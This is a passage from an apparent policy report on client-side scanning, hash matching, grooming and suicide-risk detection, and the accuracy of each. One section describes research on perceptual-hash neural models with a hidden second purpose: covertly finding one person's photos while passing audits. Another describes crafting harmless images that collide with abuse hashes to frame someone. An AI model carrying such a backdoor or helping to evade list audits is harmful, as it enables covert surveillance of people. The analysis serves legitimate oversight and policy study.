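Apple argued that its design was much more private than scanning in the cloud. This was correct, because a company that scans photos on its servers can read all of them, while Apple would have received readable data only about accounts with many matches. But according to Educated Guesswork, Apple apparently wasn't scanning iCloud photos on its servers at the time, so its users would have gone from no scanning to scanning on their phones. For people who now use Advanced Data Protection, the same system would give Apple a new way to receive information about their private photos.

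Images of survivors are already circulating, and each new copy exposes the survivors again. A matching system could find some of those copies without anyone looking through other people's photos. The IWF makes a similar case for blocking known images in encrypted apps. Its scheme would report nobody, so it would need neither a threshold nor reviewers, but it also wouldn't give the police the leads that Apple's system was meant to produce.

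Abelson and colleagues oppose the whole approach and find no possible design that would greatly help the police without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people. They credit Apple with using some of the best people in security and cryptography, but conclude that it still failed to produce a secure, trustworthy and effective system. They also argue that offenders who understand a scanner can get around it, and that scanning goes further than a wiretap because it can search files that people have stored and never sent.

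Levy and Robinson, the two British intelligence officials, disagree. In 2022 they wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, though they accepted that it needed more work. They want engineers to start from a particular harm and ask which safeguards a tool against it would need. On this approach, flaws in one design would not rule out others. For example, a phone that warns a child about grooming raises different problems from one that reports a collector of images to the police.

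Abelson and colleagues have to show that no acceptable design exists, which is hard to establish from the failings of particular designs. Levy and Robinson need only one design that works, but their paper offers proposals and no tested system. The evidence on evasion favours supporters of scanning more than one might expect. Many of the reports that NCMEC received in 2021 came from services that openly scan, so plenty of people who share this material take no precautions. But we can learn little from these reports about the most dangerous offenders, who may well be the most careful.

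### Letting outsiders check the list

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University had built a similar matching system for encrypted messages before Apple announced its own. Their protocol let a service check a picture against a hidden list without learning about pictures that did not match. When they published it in August 2021, they also warned in the *Washington Post* that the technology was dangerous. They wrote that a service could swap in a different list without its users knowing.

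In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three checks that could be added to systems like Apple's. Outside groups can certify that they approve the hidden list of images to match. The service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is on it. Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

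A newspaper that fears a government has added one of its cartoons to the list could ask for proof that the cartoon is absent, which Apple's checksums could not have provided. But this only works if someone thinks to ask about a particular image, and nobody would ask about a leaked document that only a few people have seen. The certificate covers the whole list, so the certifying groups would catch such a document if they are honest and able to check each entry. Users are notified only after a false match has happened.

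Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. Their checks make secret changes to the list much harder than under Apple's plan, but they do little about the other surveillance questions, because the system still searches everyone.

### Searching encrypted messages for a word

*SEEK* (Ghosh and Maniatakos, 2026) instead describes a system meant for investigators who already have legal permission to search a suspect's stored messages. The system tells them only whether a chosen word appears.

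It relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The sender's app encrypts each message in this way, and the service stores it. An investigator sends the service an encrypted keyword. The service then slides the keyword along the encrypted text and computes a score at every position,

$$z = n - 2d$$

where *n* is the number of bits it compares and *d* is the number that differ. For the word "go", *n* is 14: eight bits for each letter, less the one bit per letter that distinguishes capitals. In the message "Meet GO now", the score reaches 14 at "GO", because no bits differ there. Neither the service nor the investigator sees that score. They jointly subtract *n* from each score, disguise the results with random factors and multiply them all together. The product is zero only if the word appears somewhere. The investigator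 learns whether it is zero, and the service learns neither the word nor the answer.

The system made no mistakes in 10,000 test searches, but the test measured only whether it could find a string of letters, which is much easier than finding a crime. A search for "sex" would also match "Sussex". The authors accept that two people who agree on code words would escape detection. They did not test the system on grooming, where a single word seldom reveals much. An investigator also needs a suspect before using the system.

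The computing and storage demands are high but not prohibitive. Searching about a month of one person's messages took 12 to 13 seconds of computing, and searching a five-year history took a little over 12 minutes. Storage is a bigger burden, because even a short message takes up about 128 kilobytes once encrypted.

The greater difficulty is that the recipient's app has to split a copy of its secret key into two parts, one for the service and one for the investigating body. Neither part is any use alone, but together they open every message. Under this report's definition, that is no longer end-to-end encryption, because two outsiders can read the conversation if they cooperate. Ghosh and Maniatakos assume that the two bodies will not cooperate, and cite disputes in which Facebook and WhatsApp resisted government demands. That assumption fails in a country where the government can give orders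 to both.

Investigators could also learn a lot from repeated searches. The paper describes trying every word in a dictionary as impractical, and at 12.4 seconds a word, its list of 248,266 words would take one processor core about 36 days. But someone hunting for dissidents could try 500 political terms on a month of messages in less than two hours. Legal approval, audit records and limits on the number of searches would all have to come from outside the protocol.

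The table applies the report's five questions about surveillance to the three designs.

| | Apple's design | Matching with public checks | SEEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it search everyone? | Everyone who uses iCloud Photos | Everyone on the service | Only chosen accounts, if the legal controls hold, but all users must split their keys |
| Does anything leave the device? | A voucher with each photo | Depends on the matching system | Encrypted messages and half of the key to each of two outsiders |
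| Who learns the result? | Apple, then NCMEC and police | Depends on the system, but users eventually learn of false matches | The investigator |
| Can users see it and switch it off? | Yes, by giving up iCloud Photos | Depends on the service | Not without leaving the service |
| Can someone secretly change the target? | Yes, with the help of two organisations or through a software update | Harder through the list, still possible through an update | Yes, because the keyword is secret |

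### Whether the search would have spread

Abelson and colleagues predict that once a scanner exists, governments and courts will find new uses for it. They suggest that a court might first order that it be used to block intimate pictures published without consent, and that copyright owners would then sue to have it block copies of their work.

Something close to the second step has happened to a web filter. The British internet provider BT built Cleanfeed to block web pages on the IWF's list of child abuse material. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court in London to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. Matching on servers has also spread from child abuse material to terrorist material. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Abelson and colleagues also point to European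 law, where France and Germany required the removal of Nazi material before an EU-wide rule required the removal of terrorist material.

Political scanning has also happened on users' own devices, though it did not grow out of child protection. TOM-Skype, a version of Skype for China, checked users' messages for forbidden words. In 2008 the researcher Nart Villeneuve discovered that it was sending messages with politically sensitive terms to servers in China and storing them there. Researchers later extracted the word lists from the program. Encryption between the two users did not prevent this, because the software read the text at one end.

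Other feared expansions have not happened. Apple never put its list into use, so there is no record of anyone trying to extend it. Abelson and colleagues also worried about British proposals to restrict legal but upsetting speech, but the government dropped the duties concerning legal content for adults in late 2022, before the law passed.

In the British and European cases, courts, companies and lawmakers widened the searches openly rather than secretly adding targets to a list of abuse images, and many people would approve of some of the results. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule and the later public checks were designed to stop secret additions, for which there is less precedent. They would not stop a parliament from adding terrorist videos to the list by law, and the outside groups could then truthfully certify the longer list.

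## Laboratory tests of image matching, new-image classifiers and grooming detection

Published false positive rates for image scanners range from 1 in 50 billion to about 1 in 14. The low figures are for software that matches known abuse images, and the high ones are for classifiers that try to recognise new ones. Tests of grooming detection usually report accuracy instead, which makes it harder to work out how many false alarms to expect.

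### Where "one in 50 billion" comes from

The best-known error rate for PhotoDNA comes from Farid (2019), a computer scientist who developed it with Microsoft. *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to the US Congress, gives an expected rate of about 1 in 50 billion but does not describe a test.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the same number in the requirements for a matching tool that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA was ready. The tool was to mislabel no more than one image in 50 billion and to recognise at least 99 per cent of the images it was meant to find. The number therefore began as a design goal, but by 2023 the European Commission was telling the EU's lawmakers that it was an estimate "based on testing". Even if PhotoDNA made no mistakes, a test would need about 150 billion harmless images to show with 95 per cent confidence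 that its error rate was below 1 in 50 billion.

"One in a trillion" appears in two different claims. Apple's, described earlier, is an estimate of the chance of wrongly flagging an account. The other concerns PhotoDNA: *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) mentions an NCMEC study that put PhotoDNA's false positive rate below one in a trillion. Steinebach, who works at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, had no details of the study and suspected that the figure combined measurements with mathematical assumptions.

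It also matters whether an error rate is per photo or per comparison. A scanner compares each photo with every fingerprint on its list, and NCMEC has shared more than nine million fingerprints, according to Internet Policy Review. If one comparison in 50 billion produced a false match, about one photo in 5,600 would be falsely matched against a list of that length. The 2008 requirement was per image, but Farid did not specify in his testimony which kind of rate he meant.

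### Celebrities and cheerleaders

Outside researchers have to test these tools on substitute pictures because, as Abelson and colleagues explain, only bodies such as NCMEC and the IWF can legally keep abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to such images for help, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper. They used photos of celebrities to test a leaked copy of PhotoDNA and a copy of NeuralHash that they had extracted from an iPhone.

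Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, which ought to be easy to confuse, and 160,000 everyday pictures. PhotoDNA describes each picture by 144 numbers, and two pictures match if the distance between their numbers is below a chosen cut-off. After Steinebach resized or compressed the cheerleader photos, PhotoDNA recognised almost 99 per cent of them with a cut-off of 150 and more than 99.5 per cent with a looser cut-off of 175. No two different photos matched at either cut-off. Someone who deliberately alters an image can defeat the matching. Steinebach concluded that PhotoDNA is a solid algorithm, though not as good as some of the figures in public debate suggest.

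Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did find false matches, and the number of comparisons can explain why. They compared 202,599 celebrity photos with one another, about 20 billion pairs, while Steinebach made about 98 million comparisons. Even at the false-match rate for the celebrity photos, Steinebach would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of finding one.

| Test | Comparisons | False matches |
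|---|---|---|
| Steinebach: PhotoDNA, cut-off 175 | 98 million | 0 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel: PhotoDNA, cut-off 150 | 20 billion | 1 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel: PhotoDNA, cut-off 175 | 20 billion | 32 |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel: NeuralHash | 20 billion | 12 |

NeuralHash produces a 96-bit fingerprint. If those bits were random, the first false match should come after about 280 trillion pictures. Among the celebrity portraits, it came after about 70,000, because portraits resemble one another and so do their fingerprints. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no false matches with either tool. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results.

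The two studies also report different rates of missed images, but they tested different kinds of images. PhotoDNA missed about 1 per cent of Steinebach's copies, which were the same photo saved again. At the stricter cut-off, it missed 24 per cent of the near-identical celebrity photos, but these included separate shots of almost the same pose, which a tool for finding copies can reasonably treat as different pictures.

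Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also estimate that in a collection of 100 million pictures of faces, 16 per cent would falsely match at least one other picture at the looser PhotoDNA cut-off. This share grows with the collection. A scanner would not flag 16 per cent of people's photos, because it compares them only with its list. With nine million fingerprints on the list and the stricter cut-off, the celebrity results imply a false match for about 1 photo in 2,200.

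A false match rate of 1 in 2,200 is still much too high for ordinary photos. According to the European Commission, Google's reviewers rejected only ten of the items that its hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024. At that rate, ten false matches would mean Google had scanned only about 22,000 items that year, which is implausible for a company of its size. Google's matching may not work like PhotoDNA, and most photos are not celebrity portraits. The celebrity results are best read as a warning about one common kind of picture, and they also show how little support there is for the figure of 1 in 50 billion.

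### Harmless pictures made to match

Researchers have also created false matches deliberately, by making plainly different pictures share a NeuralHash fingerprint, and Steinebach cites similar work on PhotoDNA.

An attacker could incriminate an innocent person by sending them a harmless picture, such as one of a dog, altered to match an abuse image. The recipient would see only a dog and have no reason to delete it.

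Apple's design had several defences. The attacker would need to plant more than 30 pictures, and the phone's copy of the list was unreadable. The servers would check the matches with a second perceptual hash, which the attacker could not use to test pictures in advance. Finally, an employee would look at a small copy and see that the picture was harmless, such as a photo of a dog. A false report to the police would be very unlikely, though the victim would lose some privacy if a picture reached the employee. Human review is also less reliable when the planted picture is legal pornography.

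Other designs would need different defences. If the phone just blocked matching files, as the IWF proposes, the only harm would be that the victim could not send the picture of the dog. If it reported every match directly to the police, the victim could become a suspect.

### A matching model that also looks for one person

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, asked whether a government agency could also use the matching software to find photos of a particular person without anyone noticing. In their scenario, the agency supplies the software to messaging apps, can add a few images to the list, and receives the pictures that phones flag.

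They trained ten ordinary models to recognise edited copies of images. They trained another ten to do this and also to give similar fingerprints to all photos of one person, with a different person chosen for each model. The table gives the median results.

| | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden task |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Precision when finding copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
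| New photos of the chosen person found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people matched to them | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Testing the models on copied images would show no difference between the altered and unaltered ones. Testing them on random faces would not help either, because the altered models recognised almost nobody except their target.

To start the search, the agency has to add the target's fingerprint to the list. Jain and colleagues found that one entry was usually enough and that they could hide it behind a picture that seemed to belong there. Using dog photos in place of illegal images, they altered one so that it looked almost the same but had the target's fingerprint. An auditor who looked at every picture behind the list would see only abuse images and could approve the list in good faith. The public checks described in the previous section would therefore miss this attack,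 though Apple's two-jurisdiction rule would make it harder.

The attack works only if an agency has a great deal of control. If independent reviewers saw the flagged pictures first, they would find ordinary photos of someone's face and discard them. If phones blocked matches without reporting them, the agency would learn nothing. The attack also relies on training a neural network, which PhotoDNA doesn't use.

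The agency would also get many wrong hits, but it could sort them with ordinary face recognition software. In the test on faces, the altered models wrongly flagged about 83 photos in every million, or 83,000 in a billion. To rule out the attack, outsiders would need to verify both how the model was trained and what is on the list.

### Classifiers for images nobody has seen

The experimental classifiers with false positive rates of 5 to 7 per cent come from ZAC NRW, the prosecutors' central cybercrime unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. According to Vera Wilde's article in Internet Policy Review, investigators do not yet use them.

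The developers tuned these tools to miss as little as possible. On a seized drive with 100,000 harmless pictures, an investigator would have 5,000 to 7,000 false alarms to dismiss, but checking those would still be far quicker than looking through the whole drive. On a messaging service, the same error rate would produce 50 to 70 million false alarms per billion harmless images. These figures do not predict how many false alarms a service would actually have, because it would choose a stricter setting and miss more abuse.

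The false alarms included pictures of a baby in a nappy and of some flowers. A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the two groups of pictures in its training data, and those patterns may have nothing to do with abuse. Wilde doubts that better engineering can remove such mistakes.

Wilde also argues that the accuracy of new-image classifiers cannot be established beforehand, "even in principle". A matching tool can be tested because analysts have already confirmed which images are on the list, but no such list exists for images that no one has seen. Wilde cites work by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing on species missing from a sample. A biologist who has caught many butterflies can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species, but cannot tell what that species will look like. Even the estimate assumes that the butterfly population stays the same, whereas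 offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

That conclusion is too strong. A developer could train a classifier on images that analysts confirmed before 2025 and test it on images confirmed later. The later images would not be in the training data, so the test would fairly estimate recall for new images of the kind that analysts eventually find. Wilde's argument still holds for images that nobody finds, and for new kinds of abuse that look unlike anything in the training data.

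Human reviewers can measure a running classifier's precision by checking what it flags. On the social app Yubo, for example, moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the automatic flags for new abuse images and grooming in 2024. Reviewers can also closely estimate the false positive rate by dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of items scanned, because nearly everything a service scans is harmless.

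Recall is much harder to measure because reviewers would have to find what the classifier missed. If abuse images are as rare as those Microsoft found on its services, and a classifier misses half of them, reviewers would have to look through about 74 million unflagged private pictures to find 100 missed images. A service can therefore report how many new abuse images it found, but it has no practical way to measure what share of the total that was.

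Wilde wants EU law to treat known and new material separately, and to require a credible validation plan before anyone uses a classifier to look for new material. This requirement makes sense only if the classifier's accuracy can be established. To establish it, a plan could require a test on recently confirmed images, followed by a small trial in which reviewers check every flag.

### Scoring a conversation as it develops

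Grooming seldom shows in a single message. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, describe the stages researchers commonly observe. The adult befriends the child, asks more personal questions, and finds out whether parents check the child's messages. The adult then builds an exclusive bond, introduces sex, and finally asks to meet or to do something sexual online. The stages do not always come in this order.

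Software can score such a conversation by adding up evidence. One of the older methods, naive Bayes, asks how much likelier each message *m* would be in a grooming conversation than in a harmless one. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total:

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \log\frac{P(m_t \mid \text{grooming})}{P(m_t \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Before the first message, the total is the logarithm of the odds that a conversation is grooming. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, and each message is twice as likely in grooming as in harmless chat. Grooming then becomes the more likely explanation after 14 such messages.

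The method treats messages as independent, which they are not. If a shy teenager and a kind older cousin write affectionately to each other, every affectionate message raises the score, although the tenth adds little evidence beyond the first nine. Newer language models avoid this problem by processing a stretch of conversation together, so the meaning of one message can depend on the others.

The software can recalculate its score after every message and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings, which are more useful to a child. But earlier warnings are also more likely to be wrong, because the first stages of grooming look much like the start of an ordinary friendship. Most studies avoid this problem by scoring the complete conversation.

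### What 92 per cent accuracy means

*Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 26 papers. A simple type of neural network averaged 92 per cent accuracy, the paper's main figure, although two other methods in its tables did slightly better. Support vector machines, an older technique that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, averaged 88 per cent accuracy, with 86 per cent precision and 74 per cent recall.

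Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the software labels correctly, so it depends on the proportion that involve grooming. The most widely used test collection, PAN12, dates from a competition in 2012, and only about 3 per cent of its conversations involve a groomer. A program that never flagged anything would be about 97 per cent accurate on it.

Some studies use only part of the collection or add other data, which changes the proportions. If half the conversations in a test are grooming, 92 per cent accuracy is a good result. But if the software correctly labelled 92 per cent of grooming conversations and 92 per cent of harmless ones on a service where one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, the precision formula given earlier shows that there would be about 870 false alarms for each correct one. A factsheet by the children's charity Terre des Hommes credits Microsoft's grooming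 detection with 88 per cent accuracy before human review, but that figure also doesn't show how common false alarms would be where grooming is rare.

Results also varied widely around these averages. For every method in the accuracy comparison, at least 95 per cent of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would explain. With support vector machines, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 when both are perfect, ranged from 0.47 on chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online children's game, to 0.98 on PAN12. This gap is a reason to doubt that success on PAN12 would carry over to a real service, though two studies cannot prove that real chat is harder to classify.

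Another weakness of PAN12 is that its grooming conversations come from Perverted Justice, an American group that caught offenders by having adults pose as children online. A decoy wants the suspect to keep talking and incriminate himself, while a real child may hesitate, change the subject or leave. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) cites evidence that decoys, police officers and real victims write differently, and warns that models trained on sting conversations may learn the wrong patterns.

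Many of the sexual conversations labelled harmless in PAN12 come from Omegle, a website that paired strangers for chat. According to Hamm and McKeever, the organisers labelled conversations by source, so some of the Omegle chats may contain grooming. A model might therefore score well by learning to tell one website from another instead of detecting grooming.

*A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) used conversations with real victims as well as with police officers and decoys. Its models estimated how risky a conversation was instead of only labelling it as grooming or not. They failed on conversations where the adult used indirect or coded language, which contained more words outside the models' vocabulary. Slang changes quickly, so a model trained on chats from before 2012 is likely to have the same problem with today's teenagers.

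### Models small enough for a phone

Hamm and McKeever tested Meta's LLaMA 3.2 1B, a plausible candidate for the kind of on-phone grooming detector that Levy and Robinson suggest. Its billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up about half a gigabyte, which a modern phone can hold.

After further training on PAN12, the model identified groomers with an F1 score of 0.99. An earlier study reached 0.98 with a model seven times as large, though on the slightly different task of identifying grooming conversations. Model size therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to detection, at least on this collection. Hamm and McKeever sorted conversations by the groomer's tone and found that friendly ones were easier to detect than hostile ones.

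A model with an F1 score of 0.99 would still raise many false alarms on a real service. Suppose its precision and recall are both 99 per cent in a test where 3 per cent of conversations are grooming. If only one conversation in 10,000 on the service is grooming, and the model's error rates stay the same, precision falls to about 24 per cent, or roughly three false alarms for each correct one. That may be acceptable if the phone only warns the child.

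The test was also easier than monitoring chats on a child's phone. Hamm and McKeever gave the model complete conversations, so their results do not show whether it would flag grooming before a child sent a picture or agreed to meet. They also did not run it on a phone, where it would have to process several chats at once without draining the battery.

Better tests need recent conversations with real children, which are among the most private kinds of data. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a way to train a model on these conversations without collecting them. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own chats and sends back only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can work out about a particular conversation. Users' reports of groomers would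 determine which chats the model learns from. But many children do not report what is happening to them, so the model would have the fewest examples of the groomers who are best at keeping children quiet.

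## Studies of detecting suicidal crisis from text, phone data and AI chats

A suicidal crisis can't be detected by matching messages against known files. The person at risk is usually the one typing and may be hoping for help, so a service can ask users in advance whether they want it to check for signs of a crisis and whom it should tell. But users who fear what the service will do may stop confiding in it, and a detector can't find what they don't write.

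"Suicide detection" can mean recognising that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts, which a clinician can check by reading the conversation. It can also mean predicting who will later attempt or die by suicide. Many people who think about suicide never attempt it, so software can recognise suicidal thoughts well and still predict attempts poorly.

### Recognising suicidal thoughts in a conversation

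Real conversations are hard to study because they are private, but a company can study the ones on its own service. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 chats with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

A language model read each chat four times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged a chat if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in at least three readings. To test the model, clinicians read 600 random chats without knowing which ones it had flagged, and found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its recall was 100 per cent, its precision 55 per cent and its false positive rate 0.8 per cent.

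With only six cases, the true recall could be as low as 54 per cent. The precision also depends heavily on who uses Ash, since one chat in a hundred contained a real case. At the 0.15 per cent base rate that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15 per cent.

The Ash chatbot responds to signs of risk, and a separate classifier also checks for them. The classifier caught 456 of the 800 chats that the language model flagged. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The classifier therefore caught at most 85 per cent of the real cases among the flagged chats, assuming all 456 were real. In 77 of the 80 cases it missed, the chatbot had still given the user a helpline number. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

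One user had explained a private code to Ash, with symbols for self-harm and colours for how close the danger was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages. A model that has the whole conversation as context is more likely to understand such a code, which may be one reason the chatbot did better than the classifier.

Telling levels of suicide risk apart is harder. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared general moderation tools, which screen text for many kinds of harm, with language models given instructions for judging suicide risk. On low-risk mentions of suicide, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.79, while the moderation tools scored about 0.4. The moderation tools did best at identifying suicide attempts, scoring 0.71 to 0.73, but only by labelling too many other texts as attempts. Every method did badly on suicidal thoughts without any sign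 of action, scoring 0.15 to 0.32. That group had only 54 examples, and people also find it hard to distinguish deep unhappiness from a passive wish to be dead.

Conversations between friends pose another problem, because a worrying line may be a joke, a song lyric or a reply to something said earlier. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) is a set of Chinese group chats for testing whether software can use context to interpret such lines. The chats come from public Telegram groups, with identifying details removed, and are available only to accredited mental health and suicide-prevention institutions. Messages on an encrypted app would mostly be private, and people may write differently to one trusted friend than in a public group.

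### Predicting attempts and deaths

Researchers have mostly tried to predict suicide from medical records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, algorithms for predicting suicide had a recall of 45 per cent and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of everyone else. With about 0.7 per cent of the people in these studies dying by suicide within a year, precision was 6 per cent. For self-harm that needed hospital treatment, recall was 46 per cent and precision was 17 per cent.

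Results looked much better in some studies because of how researchers had chosen the participants. They selected people who had harmed themselves, added a comparison group and tested how well the algorithm could tell the two groups apart, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. Recall for self-harm in these studies was 82 per cent.

The likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, was between 6.5 and 9.9 in the combined results. The table shows what a ratio of 10, and one five times as high, would achieve in different groups over a year.

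| Outcome and group | Base rate | Precision at a ratio of 10 | Precision at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 91% |

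A messaging service is closest to the first row. Among a million of its users, about 100 would die by suicide in a year. An algorithm with 45 per cent recall and a ratio of 10 would flag 45 of those 100 people and about 45,000 others.

The last rows look more promising, but they cover a year, which is a long time to monitor someone. Doctors most need to know about the first days and weeks after a patient goes home, and the outcome is rarer over shorter periods. Only 2.1 per cent of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within four weeks, so even a ratio of 20 would give a precision of 30 per cent.

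*Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* (2026) tested algorithms on young patients in a Brazilian emergency service. The best one predicted suicide attempts with 71 per cent recall and 34 per cent precision. Its likelihood ratio was only about 3, far below the average in the review. Its precision was higher because suicide attempts were so common in this setting, affecting roughly one patient in seven, judging by these figures.

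Some evidence still supports prediction. In one study that Spittal and colleagues discuss, the 5 per cent of mental health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48 per cent of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation found that follow-up contact could be worth its cost even if the algorithm choosing the patients had a recall of only 17 per cent. Spittal and colleagues reply that more than half of those who later harm themselves or die would score as low risk and could miss out on care. They also found the algorithms no better than older questionnaires. They want hospitals to assess and help every patient who has harmed themselves.

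That reply is convincing where a score decides who gets treatment, but weaker where a score brings some people extra help without taking it from others. The review also offers little evidence about conversations, because most of its studies used diagnoses and hospital visits. A message may reveal a plan for suicide that night, which a medical record would not show. But only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so even the modest accuracy reported in the review may be overstated.

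### Sleep, movement and screens

Medical records can suggest who is at risk this year but not when a crisis will occur. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours. Phones and watches can record sleep, movement, heart rate and how much someone communicates. If these signals revealed a crisis, a phone could offer help without reading messages or other content.

The evidence for passive sensing is discouraging. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* found only eleven prediction studies by June 2024. Models that used sensor data generally did worse than models that used people's own answers to questions. Four studies tested whether adding sensor data to those answers improved prediction, and three found that it did not. Many of the studies also had serious flaws. A later review, *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, still describes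 the evidence as fragmented.

Asking people how they feel is therefore more informative and less intrusive than tracking their sleep, at least if they are willing to answer. Sensors might still help decide when to ask. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* cites evidence that combining sensor data with people's answers can improve short-term predictions.

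That study itself uses a much more revealing source, screenshots of the phone. Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, likewise compared text from people's screens with their suicidal thoughts and plans. Screenshots capture encrypted messages after the phone has decrypted them, including messages from friends who never joined the study. Such methods lack the privacy that made phone sensors attractive, however accurate they are.

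### What chat services do when they flag someone

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that one in 2,000 messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company accepts some false positives to find enough of these conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that detects acute distress in a conversation and passes the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying.

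A specialised team reviews each case before OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025). OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message and phone notification unless the parents have opted out. It accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult to be notified if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept. If the software later detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying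 way, with advice on how to talk about it but no quotations from the chat.

This design addresses several objections to surveillance because the user chooses the contact, can remove them at any time and receives a warning before any alert. But staff at OpenAI still see private messages.

Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it flags one, a banner offers the user a helpline or a chat with a trained person. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (July 2026) reported that Meta was introducing parent alerts and emergency response features for teenagers' AI chats, which go further than Anthropic's banner.

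*ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Testers at the American non-profit opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The chats lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

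Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On one, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis resources. That account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other account also produced two, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious any one chat is.

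Other explanations are possible. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. A spokesperson said most of the tests might have ended before the link became active, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The new accounts were also free, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid.

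The sample is also small. If OpenAI's system raised an alert in 22 per cent of such cases, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of a dozen accounts would trigger one. But even at that rate, most parents would not be alerted, and some of the accounts that triggered no alert had been linked for more than three hours. The test therefore casts real doubt on recall when a teenager first mentions a crisis. It cannot measure precision, because every tester was pretending to be in crisis.

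### AI chats that the company cannot read

Human review is possible only because OpenAI can read the conversation. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its chatbot in WhatsApp without Meta being able to read the conversation. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works.

The model is too large for a phone, so it runs on Meta's servers inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware meant to keep out even the people who run the server. Before sending anything, the phone checks the hardware's proof of which software it is running, and stops if this differs from the version Meta has publicly logged. The phone then encrypts the message with a temporary key shared only with the sealed area. Another company relays the message to hide the sender's identity from Meta's servers. The hardware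 encrypts the model's answer too, and the system then wipes the exchange from memory.

heise online's *Confer* describes a similar chatbot from the founder of Signal, which keeps users' keys on their own devices and also runs its model in sealed hardware.

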